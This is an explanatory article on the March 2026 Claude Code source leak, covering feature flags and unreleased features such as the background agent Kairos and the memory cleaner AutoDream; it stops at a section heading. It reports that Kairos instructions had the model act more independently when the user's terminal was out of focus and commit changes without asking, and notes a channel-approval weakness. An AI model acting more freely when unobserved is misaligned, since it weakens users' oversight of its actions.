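# Unreleased Anthropic features reported after the March 2026 Claude Code leak

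## The leak and what a feature flag can show

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the program reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands to carry it out. It started in the terminal, a text window for typing commands, and later came to desktop and web apps. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) dates its limited research preview to February 2025 and its general release to May 2025. Anthropic uses "research preview" for experimental features that it may still change or withdraw.

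On March 31, 2026, outsiders found that Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Code's source code, which the company normally keeps private. The code contained features that Anthropic had not released. In April, commentators grouped these with two other reports: screenshots of an app-building interface, which some called "Claude Builder", and claims that Anthropic had made its model Claude Opus 4.6 worse. The evidence for each of the three is quite different. The screenshots appeared on X from April 12, and no known source reports that the interface was in the leaked code.

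The leak covered only part of Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, described this part as the "harness", the software around the AI model that tells it how to use other tools and limits its behavior. The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, did not leak. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) noted that the claude.ai web application did not leak either. The leaked code can therefore show the part of a feature that runs on the user's computer, but only hint at any part that runs on Anthropic's servers.

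### How the source code got out

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages. Before publishing a program this way, developers usually run its source files through a bundler, which combines and compresses them, removes comments and shortens names. The resulting code runs normally but is hard to read. The bundler can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original and can contain the full original code. Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with the source map still in the package.

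Anthropic's changelog dates that version to March 30, according to Penligent's *Claude Code Source Map Leak, What Was Exposed and What It Means*. Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, had announced the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time the next day, according to VentureBeat (2026). The post linked to an archive of the code. The map, which VentureBeat put at 59.8 MB, exposed about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files.

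Reporters and security analysts disagreed about what was inside the source map. InfoQ described a file that pointed to the source code on Anthropic's cloud storage, where anyone could download it as a ZIP archive, and Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* gave the same account. The security company Trend Micro found the source code in the map, in a field meant for the text of the original files. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper on checking AI-generated code before release, also places the source text in that field. Both are technically possible.

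The better evidence suggests that the map contained the source text itself. A code repository listed on Ecosyste.ms contains a source tree that its maintainers rebuilt from the published map. They compared 1,902 of its files with another copy in circulation, using hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents), and every one matched. A map that held only a pointer to an archive could not have yielded those files. The archive may well have existed too. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* cites reporting by The Register that the map both contained the code and referred to a ZIP file on Anthropic's storage. That would explain why Shou could link to an archive, and why some reporters described only the pointer. Penligent treats exactly how the code became public as unresolved, but the evidence about the unreleased features does not depend on the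 answer.

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. It blamed a person's mistake in packaging the release, denied that anyone had broken into its systems, and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had leaked. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote on X that the leak came from a manual step in the release process. He declined to blame an individual and said the team had since improved the automation.

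Outsiders offered more specific explanations. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. Others suspected a known bug in Bun, the tool Anthropic uses to build Claude Code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affected a part of Bun that Claude Code does not use, according to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026). An ordinary oversight would have been enough to cause the leak, since InfoQ reports that Bun writes source maps unless a developer turns them off. *VibeGuard* names the two configuration settings at fault, but this is its own reconstruction, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Nolan also reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

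Anthropic withdrew the package, but developers had already copied the code to GitHub, and tens of thousands of further copies followed. Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice, and GitHub acted against a network of 8,100 repositories. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* reports that Anthropic partly retracted the notice the next day, asking GitHub to restore all but one repository and 96 copies of it. The code stayed in circulation, and people kept reading it for weeks.

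Some developers thought the fuss was excessive. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who wanted the code already had it, because the compressed version had always been public and a patient reader could work through it. That is a fair point about the features Claude Code already had, but many of the unreleased ones were not in the compressed version.

### How a flag hides a feature

A feature flag is a switch in a program that turns a feature on or off. *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* compares Claude Code's two flag systems. Compile-time flags take effect once, when Anthropic builds the program, while runtime flags take effect as the program runs on a user's computer.

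Take an invented feature called Forecast, which prints the local weather whenever Claude Code starts. With a compile-time flag, it would disappear from the public version like this:

1. A programmer writes Forecast in a file of its own and adds a check to the main program: if the Forecast flag is on, load that file.
2. Anthropic builds the public version with the flag off. The bundler replaces the check with the fixed value "false".
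3. The main program now contains an instruction that can never run. The bundler deletes it, along with the Forecast file, which nothing else uses. Programmers call this dead-code elimination.
4. The bundler compresses what is left. Users who download this version do not have Forecast in any form, and no setting on their computers can bring it back.
5. The bundler also writes a source map, and puts into it the text of the original files as they stood before step 2. The main program's original text still has the check and the line that loads Forecast.

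The published program contains no trace of Forecast, but the source map includes its name, the conditions for loading it and any comments the programmer left nearby. The map may not contain the whole feature, though. The maintainers of the reconstruction on Ecosyste.ms caution that it may lack some of Anthropic's original files. The map can still include the code that connects a feature to the main program when part of the feature is missing.

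If Forecast had a runtime flag instead, its code would go out to every user, and Claude Code would use GrowthBook, a flag-management system, to check whether the feature was on for each account. Anthropic could turn Forecast on for its own staff, then for 1% of users, then for everyone, and turn it off again without publishing a new version. Claude Code may rely on an outdated stored answer, so a change might not reach everyone at once. The commenter's objection holds in this case, because a patient reader could have found the feature in the compressed code before March 31.

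A third kind of gate checks whether the build is for Anthropic's employees. *Claude Code's Secret Features*, a site that catalogs the leaked code, counts more than 291 of these checks. The bundler resolves them as it does compile-time flags, so employees can have a working feature whose code is missing from the public program.

Anthropic can also put several flags on one feature. According to the anonymous catalog at leakclaude.pages.dev, Kairos, an assistant that keeps working in the background, had both a compile-time and a runtime flag. To release such a feature, Anthropic would first have to publish a version that includes the code and then turn the feature on for users' accounts, so users could have the code for some time without seeing any change.

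### Why the counts ran from 32 to 89

Within a day or two, articles were giving different totals for the hidden features, most often 32, 44 or 89, because the writers had counted different things.

The largest count comes from *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, a chapter of an online book about Claude Code's internals. It lists 89 compile-time flags by name, with the number of places where each one occurs in the code. Many have nothing to do with new products. Two detect which version of a basic Linux library a computer has. Others log slow operations, collect usage statistics or run a test tool. In the chapter's tables, 36 of the 89 flags occur only once or twice, though its summary gives 42.

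The list of 32 is at leakclaude.pages.dev, under a heading for flags whose features Anthropic removed from the public program. Allowing for a few shortened names, all 32 also appear among the 89. The shorter list leaves out most of the infrastructure flags, though a few of its entries are tools for testing or research.

It is less clear what the figure of 44 counts. On the day of the leak, Dominguez (2026), in *Anthropic just leaked Claude Code's entire source code*, advertised "44 hidden features" and "20 unshipped". The text below that headline describes all 44 as built but not yet shipped, which seems inconsistent with the 20. Dominguez's full catalog, for paying subscribers, includes infrastructure, developer tools and tools that load only for Anthropic's employees. The best reading is that 44 was an early, partial count of flags, and that about 20 of them controlled features customers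 might one day use. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked* also gives 44, in wording so similar to Dominguez's that the two probably share a source. Vibehackers, in *I Analyzed All 512,000 Lines of Claude Code's Leaked Source*, repeats the number for "unreleased capabilities". The agreement among these three articles is therefore weak evidence that each made its own count.

These totals exclude the runtime flags, which numbered more than 200 according to leakclaude.pages.dev and more than 500 according to *Claude Code's Secret Features*.

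Axios reported that the code contained "dozens" of flags for capabilities that appear fully built but had not shipped, and attributed this to an Anthropic spokesperson. This is the nearest thing to a confirmation from the company, and later writers relied on it, but it is a paraphrase. The statements that Axios, Fortune and ITPro quote directly are about packaging and customer data and do not mention features. Axios also acknowledged that one of its three examples, controlling Claude Code remotely from a phone or another browser, was already available to users.

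The list of 32 also marks voice input as working and computer use, in which Claude operates the computer's screen and other programs, as live for subscribers to two of Anthropic's paid plans. Yet both entries are under the heading for code that Anthropic had removed. Either the flag was on in the public version or the feature reached users some other way. A compile-time flag can be on or off, and a company may leave it in place long after releasing the feature, so its presence in the source code does not show how Anthropic set it. Finding out requires checking the published program or trying the feature. Some commentators did neither, and the catalog at claude-code-study-five.vercel.app labels voice "unshipped" and about 75 percent complete.

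### What a flag proves

A flag in the leaked code proves that someone at Anthropic wrote a switch for a feature, and usually that they wrote at least part of the feature too. This means a commentator didn't make the feature up. The surrounding code often shows in detail how the feature was meant to work.

A feature flag does not show that Anthropic had decided to launch the feature. Programmers put experiments behind flags so that they can try an idea without committing to it. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* makes this point repeatedly, and compares version 2.1.88 with 2.1.91, a slightly later release. Two flags for a new way of parsing terminal commands had been removed, along with the code behind them. In the same interval, another flagged feature, a mode in which a classifier decides which actions need the user's approval, had apparently opened to the public. A reader could not have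 predicted from the flags alone in 2.1.88 which of these features would survive.

A feature flag also doesn't show when a feature will launch. Programmers sometimes write dates into the code, but these reflect the plan at the time of writing, and readers can attach them to the wrong feature. Vibehackers reported that Kairos, an autonomous assistant, would have a teaser in the first week of April and a full launch in May. Other readers found those dates in the code for Buddy, a virtual pet that sits beside the user's prompt.

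Readers also tried to judge how close each feature was to completion. The percentages at claude-code-study-five.vercel.app are guesses, since nobody outside Anthropic knew what the finished features were supposed to include. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* uses a more careful method, treating the number of times a flag occurs as a rough sign of maturity. Kairos has the most, with 154 occurrences in at least 15 files. But the count measures how many parts of the program a feature touches, so a small finished feature can have fewer occurrences than a large one that doesn't work. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* acknowledges that the high count for Kairos may simply reflect a long and complicated job.

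The leaked code is a snapshot from the end of March, and Anthropic could also rename a feature, drop half of it or build it differently after that. When a similar product appears months later, it is rarely possible to tell from the code alone whether it is the leaked project under a new name or separate work that does a similar job.

For the features and claims below, the source code is the strongest evidence of what Anthropic was building. Many people had copies and could check one another's readings. Descriptions of the code are less reliable than the code itself. *Claude Code's Secret Features* promises a source reference for every claim. It and *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* both count 89 compile-time flags, but it names at least five that are missing from the other list, including one for notebook editing. The copies of the code also differed. The one that the Ecosyste.ms maintainers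 compared with their own reconstruction had 28 extra files, which they describe as scaffolding or supplementary material.

A genuine screenshot shows that an interface existed on somebody's screen and roughly what it looked like. It gives little evidence of whether the buttons worked, and an outsider usually cannot tell a product in testing from a design mock-up or a forgery. Confidence requires other evidence, such as several independent screenshots that agree or a later release that matches.

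Commentators' inferences are the weakest evidence, and most of the launch dates, completion percentages and talk of a "roadmap" come from them. Some of these guesses turned out to be right. But an inference is no more reliable than the code or image it is based on, and readers can't check it if the writer provides neither. The best evidence of whether Anthropic released a feature is the company's own announcements, documentation and release notes.

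## Kairos: an assistant that keeps working in the background

Claude Code normally waits for the user's next request after finishing a task. Kairos, a mode in the leaked code, keeps it running between requests so that it can look for useful work and tell the user about it afterwards. The name is Greek for "the right moment". Most commentators put this feature first, and Axios listed a "persistent assistant" of this kind among the unreleased capabilities.

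No known account describes anyone outside Anthropic running Kairos, so outsiders know about it only from reading the code. The most detailed analysis is *Claude Code · Internal Architecture*, which cites files and often line numbers. *Autonomous Mode (Proactive)* reprints the instructions that the program would have sent to the model. Popular articles sometimes make claims found in neither source, usually relying on a single writer.

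### From one tick to the next

Before Kairos starts, the program checks that the user has accepted the project folder as trusted and that the session does not belong to a helper agent that another agent started. It also checks that the runtime flag is on for the user's account, although *Claude Code · Internal Architecture* found a launch option, meant for a separate background program, that skips this last check.

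After that, the cycle runs on ticks, which are short messages the program sends to the model when an ordinary session would wait for the user to type. Each tick includes the user's local time, and the instructions tell the model to treat it as "you're awake, what now?" The program sends a tick only if autonomous mode is on, the session is not paused and no other message is queued.

Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* puts the interval between ticks at a few seconds. No other reading of the code supports that figure, and the model's instructions make it unlikely for an idle session. They warn that every wake-up uses a call to Anthropic's servers, and they tell the model to set its own pace with a tool named Sleep, waiting briefly while it works through a problem and longer while a slow process runs. Very long waits make the next call more expensive, because the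 servers' cache of earlier parts of the conversation expires after five minutes without activity.

On the first tick of a session, the model greets the user, asks what to work on and waits for an answer. Engineer's Codex leaves out this step when it describes an agent that runs "without you asking". On later ticks, the model looks for something useful to do, such as checking an assumption or testing a change before calling it finished. If it finds nothing, it must call Sleep. The instructions forbid replies that only report that nothing is happening, because they cost money and give the user no information. They also forbid repeating a question the user has not answered.

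The model's instructions are to prefer acting over asking when there is something to do. It may read files, run tests, change code and commit the result (save it in the project's version history) on its own judgment. If two approaches look reasonable, it should pick one and correct course later if necessary.

The model's independence also depends on whether the user is watching. Claude Code can detect whether its terminal is in focus, meaning that the user is currently working in that window. The model should lean toward acting alone when the terminal is out of focus and be more collaborative when it is in focus. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* found the same check in another file and called it a "permission escalation", which implies that the program gave the agent new powers whenever the user looked away. The code it prints shows only that the program adds something when the terminal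 loses focus, because a comment replaces the part that would show what is added. The reprinted instructions mention a focus field in the information given to the model, so the addition may only have been a notice that the user was not watching.

A background agent could also get in the user's way. If Kairos is halfway through a ten-minute job when the user returns, the user still needs to be able to type. In the best-known account, *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm*, Kuberwastaken (2026) reported a "15-second blocking budget" and wrote that Kairos would defer any action that held the user up for longer. The limit on blocking is well supported, but the 15-second figure is not, because the more detailed readings don't give it. They also describe slow jobs being handled differently. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) lists "auto-backgrounding of blocking tasks",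 which suggests that the program moved a slow job to the background and let it continue instead of postponing it. *Claude Code · Internal Architecture* supports this reading, reporting that Kairos turned on background commands automatically and made every helper agent run separately from the main conversation.

Kairos would also have shown the user less than an ordinary session, where the user sees whatever the model writes. It switched on a mode named Brief, which hid the model's ordinary text and showed only what the model sent through a tool named SendUserMessage. Kuberwastaken describes Brief as a style of very short answers. In the code reprinted in *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, the model sends a message at checkpoints "to mark where things stand", so the user would have seen progress notes but none of the work in between.

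The last part of the cycle is the log. Claude Code usually keeps what it has learned about a project in a memory file that it edits. Under Kairos, it would instead add entries to a file for the current day, with the files sorted into folders by year and month. Kuberwastaken and *Claude Code · Internal Architecture* both call these logs "append-only", meaning the agent adds new entries without changing old ones. A nightly process, which the section on AutoDream covers, would condense them into longer-term memory. Engineer's Codex concluded that Kairos "cannot erase its own history". That is a stronger claim, because it requires the program to block changes to old entries, and the published readings do not identify such a block. The files would look the same if the model were only instructed to add entries and obeyed.

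Where Kairos would run is less certain. The code includes a command that attaches a terminal to an assistant session already in progress, loads its history and shows new events as they happen. Such a session does not depend on the terminal the user started from, so closing the window need not end it. A separate flag, DAEMON, covers a daemon, a program that runs in the background without a window. Techzine also expected Kairos to run as an always-on daemon. Engineer's Codex wrote that a user could close a laptop on Friday and find on Monday that Kairos had been working the whole time. A sleeping laptop does not run programs, so this would be true only if Kairos ran on another machine. The leaked code provides for agents on Anthropic's servers, but none of the readings of the code shows that Kairos would have been one of them.

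### A test that fails overnight

Suppose a developer leaves Kairos running one evening on the code for an online shop. On the session's first tick, it asked what to work on, and the developer told it to look after the tests. The developer has given Claude Code standing permission to run the tests, edit files in this project and commit changes.

At 12:20 a.m. a tick arrives. As far as the instructions show, it contains the time but no news about the project, so the model has to check the project itself. The terminal is out of focus, which favors acting alone. The model starts the full four-minute set of tests in the background, then calls Sleep without writing a message about waiting.

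When the model wakes, one test has failed because a discount code that should have expired at midnight still works. The model could message the developer and wait, but the developer is away and the instructions discourage asking for confirmation. It reads the relevant function and finds that the shop compares the expiry time with a clock in another time zone. Converting the expiry time and changing the clock are both reasonable fixes, so it picks the conversion, edits the function, reruns the test, which passes, and commits the change.

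The model now adds to the log what it noticed, what it decided and what it did. The entry goes into the new day's file, because the program had notified the model at midnight that the date had changed. The entry's exact wording and layout are unknown. The model also sends a short message through SendUserMessage, naming the bug, the fix and the choice it made between the two approaches. It could send a notification to the developer's phone as well. None of the readings gives a rule for this, but the tick includes the local time, which the model is instructed to use to judge the time of day, so it could decide not to notify the developer at night. On the next tick every test passes and there is nothing else to do, so the model calls Sleep. In the morning the developer attaches a terminal to the session and finds the message.

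Claude Code Internals' *Proactive Mode (KAIROS)* describes an agent that commits and pushes changes (sends them to a shared server) without prompts or confirmations while the user is away. The reprinted instructions mention committing but not pushing, and they cover only the questions the model chooses to ask. Claude Code separately checks whether a command needs approval, and if no rule allows it, the program stops and asks the user. Without standing permission, the night's work in this example could have ended at the first such question.

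Anthropic seems to have been working on this problem. *Claude Code · Internal Architecture* describes "channels" that connect a session to services such as Slack, Discord and Telegram. A message from one of them would wake a sleeping agent within a second. An additional setting, off by default, would send permission requests through the same channel, and the user would reply "yes" or "no" with a five-letter code. Anthropic would have had little reason to build this if Kairos could ignore permissions altogether. The analysis also warns that an attacker who took over a server on Anthropic's list of approved channel servers could approve that server's own requests.

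### PROACTIVE and the flags for scheduled work

Kairos shares many of these features with another compile-time flag, PROACTIVE, which occurs 37 times in the code. According to *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, the two almost always appear together in a check that passes if either is on. Either flag is therefore enough to load the tick cycle, though the daily logs require Kairos. Anthropic could have built a version of Claude Code with only PROACTIVE on, which would work between messages but have no assistant mode, daily log or way to send the user files.

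*The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* suggests that PROACTIVE was either a smaller part of Kairos or its predecessor, and the code is compatible with both. A separate analysis, *KAIROS*, treats PROACTIVE as part of Kairos and reports that an environment variable, a setting outside the program, turns PROACTIVE on. The two flags share the reprinted instructions. Kairos would have added its own instructions from a file missing from the leak, and these could have changed some of the behavior described above.

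Early articles described three tools exclusive to Kairos. SendUserFile would deliver a file to the user, PushNotification would alert the user's phone or computer, and SubscribePR would tell the agent about activity on a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review before accepting it. But *Claude Code · Internal Architecture* reports that only SendUserFile depended on the Kairos flag alone. Notifications and pull-request subscriptions had their own flags, so Anthropic could release either without the rest. *Claude Code v2.1.88*, a published analysis of the leaked package, lists another Kairos tool that would suggest pull requests from the background. Kuberwastaken marks that tool as internal to Anthropic.

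Other flags covered scheduled work. AGENT_TRIGGERS let a user schedule a prompt with cron, a notation for times such as "every weekday at 9 a.m." According to *KAIROS*, the program could save these tasks in a file so that they survived a restart, allowed up to 50 of them and deleted each after seven days by default. AGENT_TRIGGERS_REMOTE moved the schedule to Anthropic's servers, where a user could create, list, change or manually run a trigger.

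A scheduled task and a tick both wake the agent without the user. The user has already decided what a scheduled task should do and when, but on a tick the model has to decide whether to do anything at all. Engineer's Codex argues that ticks require a different kind of trust, because an agent that chooses its own work needs good judgment about what is worth doing as well as the skill to do it. This is a good reason to expect the scheduling features to reach users before the rest of Kairos.

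### How much of Kairos existed

Commentators disagreed about whether Kairos was finished. Engineer's Codex called it "a fully built autonomous agent mode". According to Axios, an Anthropic spokesperson had said that the hidden features in general "appear fully built". Techzine wrote that Kairos "does not yet exist", and *Inside Claude Code* took the disabled flags as a sign that features were still in progress.

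The leak cannot settle this, because it did not include Kairos's main files. *Claude Code v2.1.88* lists 108 modules, or code files, that the program refers to but the package does not contain. They include the main assistant file, the main proactive file, the background daemon, and the tools for sleeping, sending notifications, delivering files and subscribing to pull requests. Kuberwastaken reported finding "an entire mode" in the "assistant" folder. *Claude Code · Internal Architecture* shows one ordinary source file in that folder, which loads a session's history. It marks the other four files as "build artifact", including those that would start the assistant and check whether an account could use it.

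The surviving code connects Kairos to the rest of Claude Code. The instructions for the model survived because Anthropic kept them in a file with many other prompts, and the startup checks, daily log and message display survived for the same reason. This is also why the source could contain 154 references to Kairos while its main files were missing. Engineer's Codex reported that someone had uploaded a copy of Claude Code with every experimental feature unlocked, but switching on the Kairos flag in such a copy could not have supplied the missing files.

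*Claude Code v2.1.88* attributes the missing files to the build process, which deletes code behind a disabled flag, and says that the files exist inside Anthropic. The surviving code fits this explanation because it calls specific functions in the missing files and takes type information from them, which would normally cause errors during development if the files did not exist.

The code also suggests that people at Anthropic had run at least part of Kairos. The program labels its usage statistics to show whether Kairos is active and can record how a session turned it on. One passage describes how a daemon, after a period offline, could find several scheduled tasks overdue and start helper agents for them one after another, which would stop the user from typing until they had all finished. Programmers usually write about a problem this specific after running into it, although a careful one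 could have predicted it.

Anthropic most likely had a version of Kairos that worked well enough for its own staff to try. The evidence doesn't support calling it "fully built", since nobody outside Anthropic could inspect the main files or see how well the agent chose its work. "Does not yet exist" was accurate only in that customers could not use it.

### What Anthropic released afterwards

Within two weeks of the leak, Anthropic began to release features that did parts of the same job. The dates below show the week in which Anthropic announced each feature, and come from its *What's new* (2026), a series of weekly summaries of Claude Code.

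| Flag in the leaked code | Purpose, according to code readers | Closest released feature | Week in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR_TOOL | Watch processes in the background | Monitor tool | April 6–10 |
| AGENT_TRIGGERS | Run a prompt on a schedule | Self-paced /loop | April 6–10 |
| AGENT_TRIGGERS_REMOTE and KAIROS_GITHUB_WEBHOOKS | Start agents from a cloud schedule, and react to pull requests | Routines | April 13–17 |
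| KAIROS_PUSH_NOTIFICATION | Alert a user who is away | Mobile push notifications | April 13–17 |
| AWAY_SUMMARY | Summarize progress when the user leaves | Session recap | April 20–24 |
| BG_SESSIONS | List, inspect, rejoin and stop background sessions | Agent view, then longer-lived background sessions | May 11–15 and May 18–22 |

Kairos does not appear in the digests from these weeks, and Anthropic has made no known statement connecting it with any of these features. The features are therefore counterparts to Kairos, and some resemble it much more closely than others.

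The Monitor tool has the same name as its flag, so it is probably a release of the leaked tool, perhaps with changes. It streams events from background processes into the conversation, so Claude can follow a log and react to an error as it appears. In the overnight example, Claude would see the failed test in the test program's output without checking on each tick.

The /loop command repeats a prompt. From the second week of April, users could leave out the interval and let Claude choose it, much as the Sleep tool would have done under Kairos. In the leaked source, the function that decides whether /loop is available is named "isKairosCronEnabled", so at least one publicly released feature shared code, or at least a name, with the Kairos project. However, /loop is not a release of Kairos, because the user still has to provide the prompt.

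Routines are similar in function to the leaked triggers. A user writes a template for a task, and Anthropic's servers start an agent at a set time, after a GitHub event or when another program sends a request. A Routine could run the shop's tests every night and try to repair any failure, even with the developer's laptop closed. The user would have to set this up in advance, while Kairos might have run the tests without being asked.

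In May, Anthropic added an agent view to Claude Code, which puts every session on one screen and shows which are running, finished or waiting for the user. The same week, it added /goal, which keeps Claude working across turns until it meets a condition set by the user. A week later, background sessions appeared in the list of sessions that a user can resume, and pinned ones stayed alive. By the end of May, a Claude Code user could schedule an agent, leave it working, get a notification on a phone and return to the session later. The digests from these weeks do not announce an agent that wakes up with no task and decides for itself whether anything is worth doing.

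The closest counterpart to that part of Kairos is Claude Duet, a personal agent outside Claude Code that Anthropic introduced as a research preview on October 21, 2026. Users send it messages, and it keeps working while they are away. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page describes an agent that handles a person's email, calendar and follow-ups, sends a briefing every morning and then "goes quiet until something needs you". The preview ran on Opus 5.5 and was available to Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, with a waitlist.

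Duet's rule about staying quiet closely resembles the Kairos instructions, which forbid idle status messages. The two differ more on approval. Kairos would have pushed the model to act on its best judgment and correct mistakes later, while Duet "waits for your ok when it matters". In the page's main example, Duet fills in a café's application for a health permit but asks the owner before paying the $640 fee. It also drafts an email to an investor and asks whether to send it. This difference may be because a developer can usually undo a commit, while a payment or a sent email is much harder to take back. Duet also uses the user's memory and apps from the general Claude app. Nothing published shows that it uses code from Kairos.

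### The November guide to always-on agents

On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published *Building always-on agents*, a guide by William Hu for businesses that want agents of this kind in their own products. According to the guide, an always-on agent sleeps most of the time and wakes for short periods of work called runs. In each run, the agent receives an event, completes its task and saves information for the next run. The surrounding software has five basic parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

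Kairos used ticks, the Sleep tool and scheduled prompts as timers, and daily logs as memory. Startup checks and permission requests by phone limited what the agent could do. It sent its work to the user through SendUserMessage, file delivery and notifications.

The guide can be compared most closely with Kairos on the inbox. It warns against letting every source of events call the agent directly, because two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. It recommends writing each event to a durable list, usually a database table, and having a separate worker pick up events and start the runs. Kairos also queued incoming messages, and the program held back ticks while any were waiting. Its scheduled tasks could survive a restart because the program saved them to a file. The published readings do not show whether queued messages would also have survived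 a crash.

Kairos would also have used more tokens while idle. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill model use. In the guide's diagram, a sleeping agent uses none, whereas a Kairos tick required a call to the model even when the model decided to do nothing. The difference is one of degree, because Kairos could also react to outside events through channels and pull-request subscriptions.

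The guide gives two reasons for the renewed interest in such agents. Newer models are better at judging what users want and when to check with them, and they cost less to run. The guide cites a benchmark of long coding tasks on which Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. The saving on typical work was 40%. Both improvements are relevant to the weak points of Kairos, whose instructions repeatedly warn the model about wasted calls and rely on it to choose its own work. They may help explain why Anthropic released the scheduling and notification features in the spring and a proactive agent only in October, but the company has not given its reasons.

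The overlap between the guide and Kairos is only weak evidence of a shared history. Any agent that works unattended needs some way to wake up, remember, stay within limits and reach its user, so a team that had never heard of Kairos would probably have come up with a similar list.

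## AutoDream: tidying the agent's memory between sessions

Claude Code carries information from one session to the next only through files it can read. One of these is CLAUDE.md, where users write standing instructions. In February 2026 Anthropic added auto memory, which lets Claude keep its own notes on a project. Sawers (2026), in *Anthropic tests ‘auto dream’ to clean up Claude Code's memory*, lists build commands, debugging discoveries and style preferences among these notes. The notes are in topic files, with MEMORY.md as their index. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index at the start of a session, whichever comes first. Claude opens the topic files as needed.

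Auto memory added notes but had no separate process for tidying them. In *Does Claude Code Need Sleep?*, 灯里/iku called this the "write-and-forget" problem: Claude repeatedly saved similar notes, and notes about abandoned tools were never removed. 灯里/iku eventually turned auto memory off. *Claude Code Memory 2.0* describes notes that named the project's database as MongoDB on one line and PostgreSQL on another, and an undated entry about a change made "yesterday". An agent that reads such notes may follow the wrong one, and useless lines leave less room in the index for useful notes.

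AutoDream was a background agent for cleaning up these notes. A comment in *source dump of claude code*, a copy of the leaked files, shows that Anthropic moved AutoDream's prompt into a separate file so that the feature could ship independently of the Kairos flags. This contradicts commentators who, as *Inside Claude Code* did, often presented AutoDream as part of Kairos. A related command, /dream, was still behind the Kairos flags in the leaked version.

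### When a run starts

Claude Code considers starting AutoDream after every turn, meaning each time Claude finishes responding to the user. Most turns should not trigger a run, so the program makes the cheapest checks first and stops at the first failure. *Dream*, an independent reading of the code, gives this order:

1. AutoDream is on for the user's account.
2. At least 24 hours have passed since the last run.
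3. At least ten minutes have passed since this session last counted the project's other sessions.
4. At least five other sessions have been active since the last run.
5. No other copy of Claude Code is already tidying the same notes.

*How Claude Dreams*, a second reading, gives the same thresholds and order. The 24 hours and five sessions are defaults that Anthropic could change through the runtime flag, so some users may have had different thresholds.

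The second and fifth checks use the same lock file. Its modification date records when the last run began, and its text identifies the process that started it. Starting a run updates the date, so the 24-hour check fails in every other session while a run is in progress. The fifth check therefore matters mainly when two sessions reach it at almost the same moment. Each writes its process number into the file and reads it back, and the session that finds the other's number stops.

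If a run fails, the program restores the old date so that a later turn can try again, but nothing restores it if the whole program crashes. *Dream* says another session can take over the lock after an hour, but the code in *source dump of claude code* allows this as soon as the crashed process is gone. The one-hour limit matters only if a process with the same number still seems to be running. Either way, the next attempt would normally come about a day later, because the crashed run has already reset the 24-hour clock.

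None of these checks depends on whether the user is idle, so despite its name, AutoDream could start in the middle of a working day. It ran in the background so that the user could carry on. *Claude Code Source Leak* was wrong to say that AutoDream needed "24 hours of silence", and Kevin, in *I Read the Leaked Claude Code Source*, was wrong to say that it started when the developer stopped typing.

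### What the agent reads and changes

Once the checks pass, Claude Code starts a helper agent with a four-stage prompt. In the first stage, the agent lists the files in the memory folder, reads the index and skims the topic files, so that it improves existing notes instead of duplicating them.

In the second stage, the agent looks for new information. It starts with the daily logs that Kairos would have kept, if there are any, and then looks for notes that contradict the current code. It turns to transcripts of past sessions last. These can be enormous, so the prompt limits it to searching them for narrow terms, and only for things it already suspects matter.

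In the third stage, the agent merges new information into existing topic files, deletes facts it has found to be false and replaces expressions such as "last week" with dates. In the fourth stage, it brings the index under 200 lines and about 25 KB, with one short line for each topic file. It also removes entries for outdated notes and corrects remaining contradictions between files.

Both readings of the code report the same limits on the agent. It may read any file, including the project's code and the transcripts, but it may edit files only in the memory folder. It can run only read-only commands, such as those that list or search files, and it cannot start other agents. *How Claude Dreams* adds that it cannot delete a file, though it can empty one.

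### Six sessions in three days

Suppose AutoDream last ran on a project at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 2, during a session the developer kept using until 11 a.m. The developer opens five more sessions by Wednesday afternoon. The table shows what happens after the first turn of each.

| Session | First turn ends | Hours since last run | Other sessions active since then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
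| 2 | Monday, 2 p.m. | 5 | Not counted | Too soon |
| 3 | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 25 | 2 | Too few sessions |
| 4 | Tuesday, 3 p.m. | 30 | 3 | Too few sessions |
| 5 | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | 48 | 4 | Too few sessions |
| 6 | Wednesday, 2 p.m. | 53 | 5 | Run starts |

Session 1 counts because the developer kept using it after Monday's run began. The current session never counts, so the next run can't start until the sixth session, even though the 24 hours ended on Tuesday morning.

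The memory folder has an old note in releases.md, "Releases go out on Fridays." On Tuesday, Claude saved another in schedule.md, "Yesterday the team moved releases to Wednesdays." The agent notices the conflict when it skims the files. The code has no record of release days, so the agent searches the transcripts for "release" and finds Tuesday's conversation, in which the developer explained the change.

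It then rewrites the note in releases.md as "Releases go out on Wednesdays. The team moved them from Fridays on March 2, 2026." It empties schedule.md and removes that file's line from the index. The developer sees a short notice that Claude Code has improved some memories. The next run can start no earlier than 2 p.m. on Thursday, and only if five other sessions have been active by then.

### How tidying can damage the notes

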